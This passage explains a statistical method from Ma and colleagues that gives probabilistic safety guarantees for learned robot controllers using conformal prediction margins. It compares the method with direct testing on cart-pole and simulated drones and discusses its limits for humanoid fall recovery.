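Here α is the share of runs that may leave the margin, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. Ma and colleagues set α to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula guarantees a safety probability of only 83%. Setting both values to 0.01 raises this maximum to 94%, but a smaller α also widens the margin, so fewer starting states pass.

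Direct testing can give a stronger result. If all 1,000 recorded runs were safe, the earlier formula would put the failure rate below 0.3% over the same number of steps, at 95% confidence. The advantage of the new method is that training can use the predicted margin to make the controller easier to verify. On cart-pole, the new controller's guaranteed probability of safety stayed high for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the five methods compared with it had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On simulated drones, some of the other methods also had strong guarantees, but only because the drone hardly moved, so safety figures need to be reported with a measure of task performance.

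The theorem assumes that the margin is reliable from every starting state. Conformal prediction normally ensures this only on average over starting states, so the margin could be too narrow in the most difficult postures. Ma and colleagues also assume that the controller observes the full state, which a falling humanoid can't do. The guarantee is that a robot that starts safe stays safe. To apply it to recovery, a designer would have to start the runs in disturbed states, treat only falls as unsafe, and check separately that the robot returns to the safe set in time. The recorded runs would also need to include pushes like those the robot will meet, because the margin isn't guaranteed to hold for harder ones.
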